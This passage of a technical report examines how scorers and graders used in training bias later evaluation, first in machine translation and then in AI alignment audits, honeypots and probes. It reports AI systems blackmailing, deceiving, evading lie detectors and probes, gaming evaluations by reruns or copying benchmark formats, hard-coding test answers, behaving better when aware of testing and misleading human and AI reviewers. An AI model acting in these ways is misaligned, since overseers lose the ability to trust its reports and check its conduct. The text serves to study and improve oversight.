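The correction works only if the rated inputs are a random sample of the same comparison that the scorer graded. Suppose the developer saves money by reusing 200 old ratings of two untuned systems. The scorer's difference between those systems was 3.8, and the raters' was 3.5. The formula would then give 3.5 + (4.0 − 3.8) = 3.7, more than three times the 1.2 that ratings of the trained model gave. The old ratings show how far the scorer errs on ordinary text, but training moved the model toward text on which the scorer errs more.

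The developer should also not use these ratings to choose a checkpoint, because the top-rated checkpoint would probably lead partly by luck, and the estimate would again be too high.

Drift also makes the scorer less useful, though it doesn't bias the estimate. In the normal example, the correlation between score and quality was 0.50 among all candidates and 0.30 among the winners of best-of-16 selection. With perfectly consistent raters, the scorer would reduce the number of ratings needed by 25% for unselected outputs but only 9% for selected ones. A developer who uses a scorer's published agreement with people to decide how many ratings to collect will therefore collect too few. Gao and colleagues did not separate systems tuned to a metric from the rest, so the savings for a heavily optimized model could well be lower than those in their table.

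Landesberg and Narayan's 2025 work on causal judge evaluation uses a small set of trusted labels in another way. They fit a curve that converts a cheap judge's scores into predicted labels, then apply it to all the outputs. The curve can stay accurate under best-of-*n* selection by the judge, which, at least in the normal model, changes how often each score occurs but not the average quality of candidates with that score. This is not guaranteed after training, because the model may reach the same high score with a new kind of text. The curve can also be unreliable at the top of the scale, where the original outputs provided few labels. A developer needs fresh trusted labels on the trained model's outputs to check whether the curve's errors still average zero.

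### Blinded human comparison

The most direct evidence comes from human raters, who see the outputs of the trained and untrained models side by side, in random order and without labels, and say which is better. Liu and colleagues did this for their repaired MetricX reward, and native speakers preferred the trained model's Azerbaijani-to-Portuguese translations by 42% to 24%.

Only about 150 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of a significant result for a gap of that size. For a gap of 5 percentage points, with a similar share of ties, the developer would need roughly 2,100. A small human evaluation that finds no difference, such as Google's 2016 evaluation of 500 sentences, is therefore weak evidence that training achieved nothing.

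Even when blinding hides the models' names, raters will soon recognize the trained model if it writes longer answers or always opens with the same phrase. They may also prefer these patterns for the same reason the scorer gave them high scores. Raters may miss faults that only show up across many outputs, such as hundreds of stories with the same opening line. Giving some raters a batch of outputs from a single model would help them notice these faults.

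Human raters are also less independent of the training scorer than they seem, because the scorer often learned from people who followed the same instructions. If both groups tend to overlook mistranslated numbers in fluent sentences, training may produce more of these errors without the new raters noticing. The prediction-powered estimate has the same weakness, because it treats the raters' judgments as the true quality when it corrects the scorer.

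Giving raters different instructions can reduce the overlap. Chaganty and colleagues asked raters to highlight the passage that supported each answer, which substantially improved the ratings without raising the cost. These raters marked more than a quarter of the benchmark's reference answers as wrong. The researchers inspected 30 of these answers and agreed with the raters on about 95% of them. For translation, a developer could ask bilingual specialists to mark errors against the source, or have someone check names, numbers and omissions separately from overall quality.

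### What a paper should report

Readers can weigh a reported gain only if they know how the scorer and the model came into contact. A paper should therefore state:

- every stage at which a scorer affected the model, including data filtering, choice of checkpoint and the weights it started from, with the scorer's exact version and whether it read a reference;
- which of the reported metrics had a part in training, and what the others share with them, such as human ratings, base model or maker;
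- how much optimization took place, for example the number of candidates or the KL divergence, and how the team decided when to stop;
- results for the same model before training, under the same decoding method, on every metric the team calculated and not only on those that improved;
- how well the scorer agrees with people on outputs of the final model, for the same input;
- how many outputs people rated, how the team sampled them, what instructions the raters had, how well they agreed, and the confidence interval for the human gain.

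For language-model judges that choose between answers, Landesberg recommends reporting at least four figures: the overall correlation, the correlation within prompts, the recovery rate and how often the judge picks the best answer. He also recommends reporting ties. All of these can change during training, so measuring them only on the untrained model's answers is not enough.

Teams should also publish the outputs themselves, from before and after training, for a random sample of inputs. This takes very little effort and lets other researchers grade the same texts with new raters or with scorers that did not exist when the model was trained.

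## Alignment evaluations when training and testing share a grader

Alignment evaluations measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it deceives users or sabotages work to avoid being replaced. Another model usually grades the behavior, much as a learned scorer grades translations. Developers often train the model to behave well using the same written rules or a related grader, so a better result, like a gain on a training scorer, may only show that the model has learned to satisfy the grader.

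### How developers measure alignment

Some evaluations, called honeypots, put the model in a scenario where misbehaving would help it reach a goal. In one, the model handles an organization's email and learns that a man named Kyle is having an affair and is about to decommission the model. Researchers count how often the model blackmails him.

Automated audits cover more situations because a model invents them. Anthropic, which develops Claude, built an open-source audit tool called Petri. A researcher gives an auditor model a short seed instruction, such as to disguise a harmful request as role-play, and the auditor then talks to the model under test. The auditor can write that model's system prompt, invent tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than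 170 ready-made seeds.

Anthropic runs a larger audit on its own models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method used for Claude Mythos Preview, reports 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions. The judge model scores roughly 30 kinds of behavior. Anthropic also grades its models against *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a detailed description of the values and behavior the company wants.

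To validate an audit, researchers give a model a known flaw and check whether the audit finds it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations found seven of ten implanted behaviors. In another test, a different agent examined a model trained to keep its goal secret and uncovered the goal 42% of the time. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that had learned to pass the audit would be harder to catch, just as a metric is less reliable on translations optimized for it.

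### Where training and testing can overlap

Anthropic openly uses the same written standard, its constitution, in training and testing. Askell and colleagues write that the constitution "plays a crucial role in our training process". In its system card for Claude Opus 5, the report published with the model, Anthropic reports particularly high scores for adherence to the constitution, which is the result that successful training on it would produce. The scores are informative because following the constitution is part of what Anthropic wants, but they can't reveal a mistake or an omission in the document. And if the graders in training and testing both interpret a passage too leniently, the model can break the rule and still score well.

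An overlap between graders is harder to trace. In Anthropic's audit, the judge is a separate model from the investigator, but it could still be closely related to a grader used in training. Anthropic has tested its judges for favoritism. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the newest judges' bias toward transcripts labeled as Claude's is less than 0.2 points out of 10. This test detects a preference for the label but not errors that the judge shares with a training grader.

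Models also write many of the scenarios. If one model writes them for both training and testing, both will cover only the kinds of temptation that model generates. The tested model could then behave well in those scenarios and badly in others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes the related point that research agents with the same weights and training data produce results with correlated uncertainties, which can make a large set of such results weaker evidence than it appears.

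Developers' decisions can also create overlap between training and testing. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. Adjusting the training in response to such a test is a form of selecting for good results on it. Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) has a section on the influence of early alignment evaluations on training, and lists the seed instructions and the auditor and judge prompts among the evaluation materials.

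Later system cards add further checks. One from Anthropic includes a review of the training data, which could help find scenarios that resemble the tests, and Claude's own review of the assessment. The second check is much weaker because the reviewer is so closely related to the model under review. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation processes. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior, which is some evidence that the company doesn't simply tune each model until the audit score rises.

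### Training on cases that resemble the test

Kutasov and colleagues tested how much an alignment score proves when the training data resemble the test. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so its pretraining data couldn't have included it. Before further training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged across three honeypots that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

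For the first training set, Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI system had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. A language-model judge then removed the transcripts in which the assistant took the unethical option, which left about 10,000 for training. Every remaining example showed the right action in nearly the same situation as the test, yet misbehavior fell only to 15%.

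Filtering with the preference model, the reward model Anthropic used for ordinary training, worked even less well. A grader can't correct a blind spot it shares with the model it trains, and the team thinks the preference model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of what good behavior looked like in such situations.

The team got better examples by sampling responses with added instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. It removed these instructions before training. The earlier responses had often just avoided the unethical option, while the new ones more often explained why it was wrong.

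Finally, the researchers built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude drafted each reply, and another copy rewrote it to follow the constitution more closely. The results were:

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior on the honeypots |
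|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, filtered for good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The rewriting step turned out to be essential. Without it, the model trained on advice misbehaved 19% of the time.

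The last two datasets give equally good results on the honeypots. To tell them apart, Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior. The model trained on advice did best on the overall measure, while training on cases like the honeypots did not reduce misalignment on these held-out audits. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

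A model trained on honeypots would get a low honeypot score, about 1%, whether it had become more ethical or had only learned how to act in this kind of story, so the separate audit provided most of the evidence. The same score is stronger evidence of ethical improvement in the model trained on advice, because its training examples never put the AI system itself in the dilemma.

The audit wasn't fully independent of the advice data. Claude wrote the data after receiving a summary of the problem, which was that an AI system was willing to take extreme action for its own interests. Both the data and the audit reflect Anthropic's view of good behavior, so a judge might favor answers written in the style of the constitution. Because the team compared many datasets on the honeypots, the best scores there are probably slightly inflated by chance. None of this easily explains why training on so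 many more honeypots didn't improve the audit results.

### Documents about good behavior

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach models the constitution before ordinary chat training, using synthetic blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents about it, along with fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and the constitution doesn't directly mention such scenarios.

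Tests of how well the models knew the constitution were based on the same written standard as the training data, so memorization could have raised those scores. But models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less often, which memorization alone would not explain. The models had not absorbed the document completely, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

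To see whether the effect lasted, the team trained smaller models from several starting points with reinforcement learning on tasks meant to discourage harmful behavior. The models already trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout. In a separate experiment, adding unused tools and more varied instructions to such tasks produced a small but significant further improvement on the honeypots.

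OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar approach. Training on documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in settings close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic chat and agent evaluations, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. Anthropic may have had more success because its documents described one character in great detail. The later training in its persistence test may also have helped, because it used tasks that reward harmless behavior.

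Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings, he said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment, not the result of one experiment, but the team also investigates real incidents, including cyber exploits against real systems and attempts to hide disallowed actions. Lindsey's judgment is compatible with the May results, which show that some training carries over to some new tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that their audits can't rule out harmful behavior in situations the audits didn't cover.

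### An audit held back and then optimized

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, show the same audit first as a held-out test and then as a target. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each failure, the agents tried to improve a small open model on three to five benchmarks. The measure for each benchmark *b* was the share of the possible improvement achieved:

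$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents maximized the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary mean is 27% but the geometric mean is zero, so a method must make progress on every benchmark to score above zero.

Chen and colleagues kept one additional benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents and used it to choose which of the leading methods to test further. They then ran Petri as the final test and did not use its results to select methods. For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the chosen methods also did better in almost every Petri comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in Petri, so the audit was not independent of the Claude agents that devised the methods. However, the rules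 prohibited training data from the agents or any other frontier model, which removed the most direct way for Claude's style to get into the trained models.

High benchmark scores didn't guarantee good audit results. In one variation, the agents could use only methods that a judge considered novel. These methods matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks, but in the Petri audits the novel method for sycophancy did worse, while the one for power seeking did much better.

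The agents also tried to exploit the evaluation in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, they reran the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, and in ten they created training data that copied a benchmark's format. None of these attempts became a reported method.

In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve the Petri score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, the best version scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The scores are close, but the 65% model was selected for its Petri score, so only a different audit could show how much of its improvement is real.

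### Probes as rewards

A grader that reads only text can miss reasoning that the model doesn't write down. This problem is growing, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. Researchers therefore also use probes, which read a model's internal activity. A simple probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

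Here *h* is a list of numbers from inside the model, and σ converts the result into a probability. Researchers fit *w* and *b* to labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. To use the probe in training, a developer can subtract a multiple of *p* from the model's reward.

The results depend heavily on how strong the training is. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used a lie detector when labeling answers for training. With Group Relative Policy Optimization, some models learned to evade the detector and were deceptive more than 85% of the time. Training produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. Preference training on a fixed set of answers kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors, presumably because the model had fewer chances to discover what the detector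 missed.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) studied how models evade a probe, using coding tasks in which a model could cheat by hard-coding the expected test answers. Some models learned to justify the cheating in their text, which kept the probe from flagging it. In others, the internal activity changed so that the probe no longer detected deception, but this also happened when the probe was not part of the reward. Because policy-gradient training uses only the number a probe returns, the penalty puts no direct pressure on the model to disguise its internal activity. As in the lie-detector study, strong enough penalties could produce honest models.

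*Features as Rewards* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that using probes for factual errors as rewards made a Gemma model 58% less likely to hallucinate. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model couldn't avoid detection by changing its own internal activity, though it could still learn to write text that misled the copy.

Training a model against a monitor can weaken the evidence that the monitor later provides. Some safety researchers therefore want to keep probes out of training, since probes may be needed when a model's text can't be trusted. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2026 that researchers should still study probe-based training because it might prove very useful for safety. Internal activity also drifts on its own, so even a probe kept out of training may stop working, which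 weakens the case for excluding it. Whether or not a probe is used in training, it needs to be checked against labeled outputs from the final model, like any other scorer.

### What translation has and alignment lacks

In translation, human raters can judge every output, and most outputs contain something to rate. Serious misbehavior may appear in far fewer outputs. If it happens in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of including a case, so correcting a scorer with a small human-rated sample would achieve little. Even a random sample of 2,300 would contain no case 79% of the time. Audits address this by creating situations where misbehavior is more likely, but nobody knows how to convert the rate in those situations into a rate in ordinary use.

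A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate rose to roughly 8% after researchers partly suppressed the model's internal awareness of being evaluated. Suppression may have disturbed the model in other ways, so 8% isn't necessarily the rate outside tests. Still, Sonnet 4.5 was one of the models trained on synthetic honeypots, and that training may have taught it to recognize them.

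A held-out judge can't correct this error, because the model behaves well in the transcripts the judge reads. Any test that looks artificial could have the same flaw, so several tests with unrelated judges may all be wrong. Anthropic has released a Petri add-on called Dish that makes audits more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software of actual deployments. As another precaution, when Chen and colleagues optimized for Petri, they rejected any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated.

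Human judgment is also a less independent check in alignment than in translation, because models are often trained on human approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then gave people a few minutes to check the models' answers to programming problems and to questions about long passages. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 18 percentage points for the programming problems and 24 for the questions.

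The researchers could measure this because both tasks had known correct answers. Without an answer key, they would have had only the human ratings, which showed an improvement. Probing methods that detect deliberately planted deception did not detect these misleading answers, so methods validated on planted flaws may miss flaws that arise in ordinary training.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar problem with AI reviewers. AI systems sometimes write reports that convince a reviewer they have accomplished something when they haven't, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact type of cheating. A reviewer who can rerun the work or inspect its effects has better evidence than one who reads only the report.

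### The cost of withholding an evaluation

Keeping a good evaluation out of training can also leave users exposed to a real failure that training on it would have fixed. Kutasov and colleagues agree that training directly on an evaluation makes sense for narrow problems, such as weakness to a particular jailbreak. They object to doing so for the blackmail scenario because they consider the blackmail a symptom of a much broader failure.

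The case for training on the test therefore depends on how much of the failure the test covers. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 equally common kinds of situation, and training removes the misbehavior only in those the test includes. If the test covers 900 of them, training on it prevents 90% of the harm, and a developer would need a good reason to hold the test back from training. If it covers 50, training prevents 5%. The test score falls to zero in both cases, so the developer can't use it to determine which case applies.

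Withholding benchmarks from training may also make the resulting model worse, because it makes the training signal less varied. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, agents found methods that generalized when they optimized for several benchmarks, but not when they optimized for only one. Replacing used benchmarks with new ones will probably get more expensive. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when agents work for days, and that observing them reliably could take many long runs.

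Developers can limit how much training data they give up by withholding only a few scenarios that differ in setting and format, and training on the rest. If the model also improves on the withheld scenarios, little was lost by leaving them out. If it doesn't, the developers have found a failure that the training missed. They can then look for a broader fix and test it on the same scenarios, or train on those scenarios directly to protect users sooner. After direct training, they would need new scenarios to check whether the broader problem remains.
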